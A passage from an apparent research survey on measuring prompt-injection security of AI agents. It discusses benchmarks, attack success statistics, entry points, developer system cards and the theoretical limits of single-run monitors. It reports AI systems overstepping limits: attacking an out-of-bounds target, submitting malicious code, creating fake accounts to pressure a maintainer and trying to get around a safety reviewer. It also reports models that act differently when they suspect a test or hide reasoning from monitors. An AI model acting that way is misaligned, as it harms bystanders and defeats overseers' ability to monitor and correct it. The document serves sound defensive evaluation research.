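CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads outside text, so it could not complete tasks where the next step depended on what the agent found. An assistant that was switched off would get the same perfect security score on these tasks, so the score doesn't show that CaMeL can do them securely.

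AgentDyn is as one-sided as the benchmarks it criticises. All of its tasks require replanning, compared with about 6% of AgentDojo's, so a defence with a fixed plan was bound to do badly. Dana's real requests presumably lie in between, and neither benchmark measures where. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because runs otherwise stopped halfway. That rules out a safeguard that a real assistant could use before a payment.

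AgentDyn's security test is weaker than its utility test. AgentDyn uses AgentDojo's important-message attack and acknowledges that its attacks are weak against the latest models. Low attack success rates on AgentDyn are therefore not much better evidence of security than low rates on AgentDojo.

An attack success rate depends on the attacker's goals as much as on the user's tasks. In the close-to-task attacks that Gong and colleagues published in October 2026, aiming for an incorrect answer instead of a fixed goal raised the success rate on language tasks by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Aiming for a harmful answer raised it by 1.7 to 17.3 points. Both kinds of goal also raised the rate on agent tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

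Adaptive testing might miss this weakness. Searching for better ways to make the assistant email a security code will not reveal how easily an attacker could make it change the time of a meeting. Gong and colleagues wrote all their attacks in advance and did not adjust them to any model, so the higher rates came from the choice of goals.

The models also ranked differently on incorrect goals than on harmful ones. The entry point may matter too. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), covered in the next section, compares 13 models on two entry points.

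### What no successes in 629 cases would show

Suppose no attack succeeds against Dana's assistant in any of AgentDojo's original 629 cases. If the cases were independent trials with the same success probability $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{629}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{629} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/629} \approx 0.0048$$

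The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.48%. A handy approximation is $3/n$, which gives the same answer here.

The cases are not independent, however. The benchmark reuses 97 requests and 27 goals, and often a single template supplies the wording for all of them. If the assistant recognises that template, it will probably resist in most of the 629 cases for the same reason. The bound depends heavily on what we count as a separate trial:

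| What counts as one trial | Number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A security case | 629 | 0.48% |
| A user task | 97 | 3.0% |
| An attacker's goal | 27 | 10.5% |
| An attack template | 1 | 95% |

The last row is an extreme case, but it is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether a different template would work. They cannot learn that by testing one template on more tasks.

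AgentDojo's margins of error don't account for the repetition of user tasks. It reports GPT-4o's utility without attack as 69.00%, plus or minus 3.61 points. That percentage matches 434 out of 629 but no whole number out of the 97 user tasks, so the calculation evidently counted each user task once for every injection task in its suite. With 97 independent tasks, the margin would be about 9 points. The drop to 41.5% with the detector is too large for the wider margin to matter, but a five-point difference between two defences could easily be due to chance.

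Even a perfectly independent sample would estimate only the average success rate of the pool of attacks that testers drew from, and attackers do not choose at random. Suppose that 0.4% of possible injections always work on Dana's assistant and the rest never do. A random test of 629 injections would miss all the working ones about 8% of the time. An attacker who found one could use it against every user of the same assistant and succeed every time.

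### Repeated attempts

Most benchmarks try each attack once, but a stranger can email Dana as often as they like. CAISI repeated its tests of five attacker goals 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when one success in 25 attempts was enough.

If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always succeed, because $1 - 0.43^{25}$ is over 99.99%. The actual figure was much lower because cases differ. If case $j$ has success probability $p_j$, the rate after $k$ independent attempts, averaged over $n$ cases, is

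$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left[1 - (1 - p_j)^k\right]$$

For example, if attacks succeeded about 71% of the time in four fifths of the cases and never in the rest, the attack success rate would be 57% with one attempt per case and 80% with 25.

Two agents with the same single-attempt rate can carry very different risks. Suppose each attack attempt on one agent has a 1% chance of success in every case, while attacks on another always succeed in 1% of cases and never in the rest. Both agents score 1% on a benchmark that tries each case once. After 25 attempts per case, attacks on the first agent will have succeeded at least once in about 22% of cases, compared with 1% for the second. A developer has to run the same cases repeatedly to tell the two agents apart.

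An average over goals also gives a harmless email the same weight as a serious attack. CAISI's five goals ranged from sending an innocuous message to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The 57% average did not show that running a malicious program had both a high success rate and severe consequences. CAISI recommends reporting the results for each goal separately.

### Large collections of similar attacks

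Developers also use successful attacks to train agents. They run a program that generates injections, keep the ones that work and train the agent to resist them. But He, Wang and colleagues found evidence that a larger collection of attacks doesn't necessarily produce a safer agent.

Researchers compared two attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 AgentDyn cases. Against a small model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of cases and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing the user's task and ignoring the attacker's. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that neither had been trained on. The most effective of these attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy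 trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% of the time against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already complete, it earns its reward by repeating the trick. Both generators include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a generator can satisfy them by rephrasing the same idea. Thousands of successes may therefore represent only a few weaknesses, just as 629 cases may test only one template.

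The evidence for the explanation is stronger than the evidence for the headline result. The researchers had a language model describe how each injection worked, then grade how well the techniques collected so far explained attacks from another source. For both generators, the score soon stopped improving as more techniques were collected. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons, but the difference was big only in the one above, at 19 cases against 11. In the other three, it was one or two cases out of 40.

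The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives the generator an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. Three models trained on the resulting collection each withstood adaptive attacks in at least 90% of the 40 cases. When not under attack, the trained Qwen3-4B completed 63 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, up from 60 before training.

These percentages come from 40 AgentDojo cases that the researchers chose because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. That makes the cases a hard test for a defence, but the percentages do not estimate how often attacks would succeed on AgentDojo as a whole. A 10% rate on these cases therefore describes a different level of security from a 10% rate on the full benchmark.

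## Benchmarks in different deployment settings

A stranger can reach Dana's assistant only by writing something that one of its tools will return, such as an email. Other agents read web pages, pop-ups, third-party tool descriptions, or messages from other agents. Different people can use each route, and a developer who has tested one route needs to know whether the result holds for the others.

### The same text in two places

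An agent starts from text that includes a description of each tool. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* gave the agent a tool that an attacker controlled. It put an injection with the same wording in either that tool's description or its output, and left AgentDojo's tasks, goals and checks unchanged. It tested 13 models in all four suites.

Averaged over all the models, the two places were similarly dangerous. Attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time from outputs and 31.5% from descriptions. Individual models differed far more, and in both directions:

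| Model | Injection in the tool's output | Injection in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Among the 78 possible pairs of the thirteen models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between injections in tool outputs and injections in tool descriptions. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 39 pairs would change order, so a model's rank on tool outputs barely predicts its rank on tool descriptions. Some of the reversals are between models with nearly equal scores, where chance could decide the order.

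The study also measured how far testing outputs alone would underestimate each model's higher rate. The mean underestimate was 9.1 percentage points but the median was only 1.4, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for about four fifths of the total. For most models, testing outputs alone gave a result close to the higher rate. But those two models were the only ones with a success rate under 10% on outputs, so a developer who chose a model by that score would have picked one of them.

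Some of the gap may arise because the model always receives a tool's description but receives its output only if it calls the tool. GPT-5.4 followed none of the injections in 403 tool-output cases, but the rate alone does not show whether it resisted them or seldom called the tool.

Attackers also differ in which of the two places they can write to. The stranger who emails Dana can put text into a tool's output but cannot edit the description of her mail tool. A company that supplies her with a calendar add-on can write both the add-on's description and its output. Gemini 3 Flash's 74.6% would therefore matter a great deal to Dana if she installs add-ons from strangers, but little if all her tools come from a supplier she trusts.

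How well defences worked also depended on the entry point. With three models in the Banking suite, repeating the user's request reduced the success rate of attacks through outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%. Attacks through descriptions succeeded 54.6% of the time with this defence and 51.1% without it. Marking outside text with special characters made little difference at either entry point. A filter that withholds tools the task doesn't seem to need stopped every attack, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

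The more dangerous entry point for a model tended to stay the same from one suite to another. Predictions of it for one suite, based on the other three, were correct in 76.9% of 52 cases. Always choosing the tool's output would have been correct in 60% to 65% of cases, depending on how ties are counted, so a model's record on other suites helps somewhat. The predictions did not generalize to unfamiliar model families.

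### Web browsing and computer use

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that a test result applies to a whole system, which consists of the model, the program around it, the environment it acts in, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. A benchmark fixes all four, so two benchmarks of the same model can differ in who counts as trusted and what counts as a violation.

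WASP, a web benchmark, assumes that the user and the operators of two websites are trustworthy. The attacker is an ordinary member of those sites who can post text. The o1 agent completed 16.7% of the attacker's tasks.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. Its benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 tasks in which the user makes an innocent request and the harm appears later. In 159, the danger is in the environment, such as a phishing site that asks for a password or a pop-up with misleading advice. In the other 141, the agent causes the harm through its own work, for example by forwarding a document that contains passwords.

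A task counts as a successful attack only if something harmful actually happens. Opening the phishing site is safe, but submitting personal information to it is not. For pop-ups, a program checks where the agent clicked. For everything else, GPT-4o judges the run with the help of a written description of what would count as harm in that task. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of human experts on two systems, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.945 and 0.864. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

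Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48%, while most of the openly available models exceeded 90%. When Ding and colleagues rewrote the requests to state the harmful aim openly, the rates dropped substantially. The models could therefore recognise many of these harms but often didn't check for them once an ordinary task was under way. The Claude models' safety training mostly took effect in the first few steps.

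OS-Blind's 73.0% and WASP's 16.7% measure different things. OS-Blind runs each task three times and counts a task if any run causes any of the listed harms, while WASP requires the agent to complete one particular goal. In OS-Blind, the user's own request also leads the agent towards the danger. Unlike WASP, OS-Blind does not score useful work.

### Coding

A coding agent usually has a command line, so an attacker who controls it can do almost anything the user can. But its work is easier to inspect. Zhu and Cai suggest that a narrow coding agent whose changes are listed and tested may be easier to verify than a stronger model that works by clicking on a screen.

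*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson et al., 2026) adapts existing benchmarks to test teams of agents. In its coding test, the agents repair real open-source programs in an isolated environment while one of them works for the attacker. The compromised agent ran on GPT-5.4. Having the much weaker GPT-5 Nano review each of its actions reduced the attack success rate by 60 percentage points.

The attacks in this test come from a malicious member of the team, which is a different problem from a stranger's text in a bug report. They also follow fixed templates. Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that a full test would need attackers who try to get around the reviewer, and the previous section showed how much testing with fixed attacks can overstate protection.

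### Third-party tools and skills

Developers often get an agent's skills from other people, and those skills can be malicious. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* instead tested five models on harmful requests with and without benign skills, so the untrustworthy party was the user rather than the skill's author.

Skills raised the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the unsafe action rate by 10.3 points. This rate is the share of harmful requests on which the agent carried out at least one forbidden action, and it rose for every model on all three benchmarks. For example, a skill for sending files to several people would help Dana's assistant send someone's medical records just as it would help it send meeting notes.

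Useful advice in the skills seems to have made the agents act unsafely more often. The unsafe action rate was 53.4% with skills that matched the request, 43.4% with skills chosen at random, and 39.1% with irrelevant text of the same length, so the added length of the text does not explain the effect.

The study also compared individual runs with and without skills, apparently all from Qwen3-30B, since the counts match that model's. Of 151 requests the model had handled safely without skills, 50 led to an unsafe action with skills. In 24 of those 50, the agent never achieved the harmful goal, so a benchmark that counted only completed goals would have missed nearly half of the new violations.

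A program that checked each tool call before execution lowered the unsafe action rate by 23.8 to 46.2 points, depending on the benchmark, and the agents kept some of their gains on legitimate tasks. The experiment did not cover malicious skills, which an agent may follow even if it resists harmful users.

### Memory across sessions

AgentDojo starts each case with a fresh environment, so it cannot detect an injection that enters memory in one session and takes effect in another. The memory study used earlier to audit a judge carried memory forward but had no attacker. A low rate on one test is therefore no reason to expect a low rate on the other. Dana would need a third kind of test, in which a stranger's email changes a saved note and the harm follows days later.

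### Several agents together

Hagag and colleagues compared four defences against a compromised agent, colluding agents, and a harmful user. No defence worked against all three threats. The checks that reduced a single compromised agent's success by 60 points gave no measurable protection against colluding agents. This result is plausible because each colluding agent can contribute a step that looks harmless, and the checks evaluate steps one at a time.

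A team's attack success rate also depends on its size, because an attack counts as successful if any agent carries out a harmful action. If four agents each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the team's rate would be $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$, even though no agent would be more likely to do so than it would be alone. The framework therefore also reports how far the attack spread through the team.

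Splitting a task between agents can make a cautious model less cautious. In OS-Blind, the attack success rate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 73.0% to 92.7% when it worked inside CoAct-1, a system in which one model plans and another operates the screen. GPT-5 was the planner, so the comparison changed the models as well as the number of agents. With Claude in both roles, the published results give a rate of 90.7%, still a large rise. Ding and colleagues think this happens because the model operating the screen receives subtasks that no longer reveal the harm.

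Part of the rise may simply be due to a higher step limit, which gives an agent more time to reach the harmful outcome. Claude could take 15 steps when working alone, whereas CoAct-1 allowed up to five subtasks of five steps each.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks published with it, describes a test of messages between agents that nobody had asked to cooperate. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it engaged with the board in 27%. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol took the unauthorised action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board. OpenAI repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the rates do not estimate how often it happens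 in ordinary use.

### Medicine and finance

In a hospital or a bank, an agent's mistakes can harm people who never gave it any authority, and benchmarks rarely represent these people. Zhu and Cai distinguish them from the user and argue that they need their own ways to be informed, to object and to seek a remedy.

MedAgentBench has no attacker. Ghafouri's study of clinical judges inserted errors into its runs but did not add an attacker. A hospital therefore could not use either one to predict how an agent would handle a referral letter containing a prompt injection.

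For finance, AgentDojo's Banking suite includes an attacker. Across the 13 models in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, attacks succeeded 38.7% of the time through tool outputs and 36.4% through descriptions. The suite simulates one customer's account, without the bank's fraud checks, a required second approver for large payments, or the records that a regulator could demand, any of which could stop or expose a bad payment.

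The table below shows results for each setting. The agents, attacks and ways of counting differ from row to row, so the results can't be used to rank the settings by risk.

| Setting | Who is trusted | What the attacker controls | How a violation is judged | Main result | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing (WASP) | User and site operators | Posts on two sites | Program; LLM judge for attempts | o1 finished 16.7% of attacks | Sites run by the attacker |
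| Computer use (OS-Blind) | User | Sites, emails and pop-ups in some tasks | Click position or GPT-4o | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: harm in 73.0% of tasks | Whether the agent does useful work |
| Coding in a team | User and the other agents | One agent | LLM judge | Checking each action cut success by 60 points | Attackers who adapt |
| Honest skills | Skill's author | The user's request | Benchmark's safety criteria | Unsafe actions up 10.3 points | Malicious skills |
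| Long memory | Everyone | Nothing | LLM judge; search for passwords | Violations mostly rose as memory grew | Planted memories |
| Colluding agents | User and the other agents | The agents that collude | LLM judge | Checking each action had no measurable effect | Attackers who adapt |
| Medicine (MedAgentBench) | Everyone | Nothing | Program that trusts the tool's reply | 0% to 71.33% of record changes marked correct | Attackers and real changes to records |
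| Finance (AgentDojo Banking) | User | One tool's output or description | State check | 38.7% and 36.4% | The bank's own controls |

### Figures that developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic test their models before release and publish attack success rates that are often far lower than those above. Some of Anthropic's figures below come from other people's summaries of its cards.

| Model | Setting | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
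|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and computer use (Gray Swan) | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Up to 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | One attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser | 148 cases, no added safeguards | 80.41% |
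| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | One attempt | 0.43% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser | 148 cases, no added safeguards | 0.68% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Coding | Adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

The Opus 4.6 figures for coding and repeated attempts come from SuperAlign, and the comparison with Mythos Preview comes from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a page of notes on Anthropic's results. These results are good evidence that the setting matters, because the same model withstood every attack in coding but failed on most of the browser cases. Anthropic has therefore tested coding, computer use and browsing separately, with attackers who adapt, and has run a live bug bounty.

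They are also good evidence of progress. In computer use, single attack attempts succeeded about a fortieth as often against Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, as against Opus 4.6. Only one of the 148 browser cases succeeded against Mythos Preview, compared with 119 against Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic reported further gains in all three settings for Claude Opus 5 over Opus 4.8.

Comparisons between developers are much less reliable. The 0.21% and 8.5% figures are both for GPT-6 Astra. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, so repetition alone does not explain the difference. The attacks also differ. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, chose 1,810 attacks from its own contests, whereas OpenAI generated its attacks with a model called GPT-Red.

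OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios on a copy of a 2025 injection contest, compared with 13% for human participants. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models. Astra's score on GPT-Red's attacks therefore shows resistance to the kind of attacker it was trained against, and a different attacker may succeed more often. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but the card doesn't mention a similar precaution for injections.

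Extra safeguards can also change the rates. Classifiers and other protections reduced Opus 4.6's rate in the browser from 80.41% to 7.43%, but its rate in computer use with 200 attempts fell only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Readers cannot tell from a model's name which safeguards apply. Fable and Mythos are one model with different protections against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

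Figures from different cards by the same developer may not be comparable either. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in coding, while Digital Applied (2026) reports 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8. A harder test is a more likely explanation than a worse model. OpenAI's card offers a clearer case because both figures are for the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer in 5% of runs, but an appendix written 19 days later reports 7.3% on a slightly updated test.

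OpenAI also retires tests that recent models pass almost perfectly. Two of the retired tests covered different routes into the agent, connectors (which link the model to outside services) and function calls. According to NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on the connector test and 0.910 on the function-call test, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

The October figures for GPT-6 Sol show how hard such numbers can be to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and the smaller GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%, which correspond to attack success rates of 2.87% and 4.20%. These percentages come from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card, which presents the results as a plot.

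TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna for the previous generation. The two generations' figures would mean that Sol improved and Luna got worse, but OpenAI states that both models improved substantially on their predecessors. Either the test changed between the two cards or at least one figure is wrong, so these numbers are not a reliable way to compare the generations.

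OpenAI also tests whether agents cause harm without a prompt injection, using simulated email, messaging, sales and project software. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task has a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. A written policy on when to ask the user for approval lowered these rates to 8.0% and 3.0%.

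The policy helped most with payments, where Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which happened in 4.3% of cases without the policy and 4.5% with it. A rule to ask first works only if the agent recognises that it is about to disclose something, and an assistant that puts Tom's sick leave in a project summary may not recognise that it is doing so.

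### Incidents outside the test environment

A benchmark can measure how often an agent fails under fixed conditions, but it usually leaves out the real credentials and affected people involved in real-product incidents. The best-known injection of this kind is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers identified in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many offices use. According to Cross, a crafted email with hidden text could make Copilot send out confidential data without any action by the user. This is essentially the same attack as the one on Dana's budget.

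Other flaws lie outside the model. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. The way the toolkit connected the model's output to tools let an injection run unauthorised code. A benchmark that tests the same model with different software would not find these flaws.

Incidents like these show that an attack is possible, but not how common it is. Calculating a rate would require the number of emails Copilot processed, the number of attempted attacks, and the number that succeeded unnoticed. Lists of incidents can also mislead. Cross includes the $40 million loss at Step Finance, while noting that it did not involve an AI agent.

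Agents can harm outsiders even without prompt injection. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and its cyber safeguards were switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

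Assuming the authorized exercise did not include attacking a bystander, this is a failure of action alignment rather than source authorization, as was the deletion of the Meta researcher's inbox. A benchmark containing only injections would have no case like it. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low after incidents in cyber evaluations.

Developers can turn an incident into a test. After its models were involved in an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI gave agents very hard hacking exercises and planted a second target in the equipment that ran them. That equipment was out of bounds, but nobody had told the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero on two planted targets is limited evidence about other tasks.

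### Models that suspect a test

A test predicts behaviour in deployment only if the agent acts the same way in both, which is becoming harder to assume. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal states in transcripts of its safety audits and had a judge score how far any suspicion of being tested affected the model's choices. The suspicion shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

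Mere suspicion of a test is even more common. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an alignment test in 96% of cases. The two percentages are compatible because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without changing its behavior.

The card gives little indication of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, as cheema points out. Suspicion could make a model look safer or less safe than it would be in real use. Dana's assistant might refuse an injection in a test because the mailbox looks artificial, then obey a similar one in her real mail. Or it might take a risk in a test because it believes nobody can get hurt. When the UK institute replayed its July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being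 tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a real target.

Replaying real work avoids some of this problem, since real requests look less like tests. OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have handled more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the judge looked for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information there. Some of the drop may therefore be because Astra writes down less of its misbehaviour.

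## Properties that cannot be checked on a single run

An agent is easier to monitor when it records more of its misbehaviour. But even a complete record of one run may not show whether the agent meets a security requirement that concerns what it would have done if a secret had been different. The standard example of such a requirement is noninterference.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for systems that several people share. A group of users $G$ does not interfere with another user $u$ if nothing that $G$ does affects what $u$ sees. To test this on a sequence of commands $w$, delete every command that came from $G$, run the rest from the same starting point and compare the output that $u$ receives:

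$$out_u(w) = out_u(w_{-G})$$

Here $w_{-G}$ is the sequence without $G$'s commands, and the equation must hold for every possible $w$. Many later versions of the definition change a secret input instead of deleting commands. Either way, the definition compares an actual run with a hypothetical one, which a log does not record.

*AgentSecBench* (2026) uses the same comparison for prompt injection. It keeps the trusted instructions fixed, lets an adversary change the untrusted text, and tests whether this can change a protected response or action.

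### What a monitor of one run can enforce

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) separates requirements on single runs from requirements on sets of runs. It models a system as the set $T$ of all its possible runs. A trace property $P$ is a set of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if $T \subseteq P$. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because each run satisfies or violates it independently of the others.

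A hyperproperty $H$ is a set of acceptable systems, so the requirement is $T \in H$. For example, a company may promise that the mean response time over all runs stays below one second. A slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast, so nobody can judge it alone. Noninterference is also a hyperproperty. Two runs, one for each value of the secret, refute a common form of it if the observer sees different outputs. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement *k*-safety if *k* runs are always enough to prove a violation, so this form is 2-safety.

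Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, had already worked out what a monitor can enforce if it watches one run and stops it before a violation. Such a policy must meet three conditions:

- It judges each run separately.
- Later steps cannot make up for a violation, since the run might end before they happen.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties. Access control is one, and so is a rule that nobody may wait more than ten minutes for a service. A rule that nobody may wait forever is not a safety property, because any wait so far could still end. Rules about information flow fail the first condition, because whether a secret affected an output depends partly on what the output would have been in other runs.

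A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak. Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. A similar rule would stop Dana's assistant from leaking her mail in a message, but it would also stop the assistant from sending her manager the summary she asked for.

### The calendar case

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply these ideas to a scheduling assistant. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to find a time for a team meeting. It may tell her colleagues when she is free, but not why she is busy. The assistant reads her calendar, works out the free slots and offers one. Here are two possible runs:

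| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | Find a time for a team meeting | Find a time for a team meeting |
| Free slots | 10:00 and 11:00 | 10:00 and 11:00 |
| Reason she is busy at 9:00 | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10:00 | 11:00 |

Both offers are correct, because Dana is free at the time offered and neither message mentions a reason. But the request and the free slots are the same in both runs, so if the assistant always behaves this way, the hidden reason determines which time it offers. A colleague who noticed this pattern could take an offer of 11:00 as a sign that Dana has an interview.

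Pandey and colleagues write the requirement as a condition on the set $S$ of the assistant's possible runs. For every two runs $t$ and $t'$ in $S$:

$$low(t) = low(t') \;\wedge\; D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(obs(t)) = \alpha(obs(t'))$$

- $low(t)$ is the declared purpose and other inputs that are not sensitive.
- $hi(t)$ is the sensitive context that the agent may read, here the full calendar.
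- $D$ keeps the part of that context that the purpose allows to affect the disclosure, here whether each slot is free.
- $obs(t)$ is what the agent discloses.
- $\alpha$ keeps the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy: the slots offered, any reason attached, the level of detail and the recipient.

The condition requires any two runs with the same purpose and the same free slots to make the same offer. Runs A and B violate it because they have the same purpose and free slots but make different offers.

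Siu and colleagues' definition of security does not obviously catch this case. The test in its data isolation clause is whether information may pass from Dana's calendar to her colleague, and it may. Provenance labels do no better, since they would also mark offers that did not depend on the reason.

### Why each run passes

Pandey and colleagues prove that if a monitor checks each run on its own and never raises a false alarm, it detects no violations of the purpose condition.

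1. Take any run $t$ and consider a system whose only run is $t$. The only comparison available is between $t$ and itself.
2. A run always makes the same offer as itself, so this system satisfies the condition.
3. Every run is therefore compliant on its own, and flagging any run counts as a false alarm.
4. A monitor with no false alarms can never flag anything, so it allows both run A and run B.

The proof holds whatever rule the monitor uses, but it depends on an unusual definition of "false alarm". If the assistant does leak and the monitor flags run B, most people would call the alarm correct. Under the theorem's definition, it is false because run B is harmless on its own.

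The result is still useful, because run B could also have come from an honest assistant that always offers the later slot. A monitor that flags run B to catch the leaking assistant would also wrongly flag the honest one. As with Dana's refund, the run doesn't contain the deciding fact, which here is the offer the assistant would have made if the reason had been different.

### Agents that choose at random

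The purpose condition is too strict for language models because they often choose at random. An assistant that flips a coin to decide whether to offer 10:00 or 11:00 reveals nothing about Dana's interview, but two of its runs can differ and so break the condition. For random agents, Pandey and colleagues therefore require that, given the purpose and the free slots, the probabilities of the possible offers do not depend on the hidden reason.

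Suppose a second assistant offers 11:00 in 90% of cases when the hidden reason is an interview and in 10% of cases otherwise, so its offers leak information about the reason. The coin-flipping assistant can also offer 11:00, so a monitor that sees one such offer cannot tell which assistant made it. Raising an alarm would wrongly flag the coin flipper, and staying silent would miss the leak. Pandey and colleagues' proof assumes that the monitor cannot read the hidden reason, but the same argument works if it can, because both assistants sometimes offer 11:00 when the reason is an interview.

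A monitor that cannot be certain may still guess better than chance. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the limit in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean runs approved:

$$BA \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,TV(P_0, P_1)$$

$P_0$ is the probability distribution of what the monitor receives from a clean system, and $P_1$ is the distribution for a leaking one. The total variation distance, $TV$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_0$ and $P_1$ assign to the same set of outcomes.

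Suppose the monitor receives only the offer, and half of Dana's 9:00 appointments are interviews. The leaking assistant then offers 11:00 half the time overall, like the coin flipper. The distance is 0, and no monitor can be right more than 50% of the time. If only a tenth of the appointments are interviews, the leaking assistant offers 11:00 in 18% of cases. The distance is then 0.32, and a monitor can be right up to 66% of the time, but only if it knows how both assistants behave.

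The written record may also contain evidence that these models omit. If the assistant writes "she has an interview at 9:00, so I'll suggest 11:00", a judge has good reason to object after one run. The judge has no such evidence if the agent doesn't write down its reasons.

Adding a guard can create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit at random, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If every run whose output differs from the secret bit is removed, the output always reveals the secret. Similarly, if a filter stopped the coin-flipping assistant from offering 10:00 right after an interview, the remaining offers would reveal something about Dana's morning.

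### Specifying the purpose

Choosing $D$ and $\alpha$ can take substantial human judgement, as Pandey and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Dana's 9:00 meeting is across town and the assistant offers 11:00 to give her time to travel. Dana may welcome this, but it lets the location of a private appointment affect the offer. The offer is acceptable if $D$ includes travel time, but it can be part of a violation if $D$ includes only the free slots. The theorem holds for either choice, so Dana cannot use it to decide between them.

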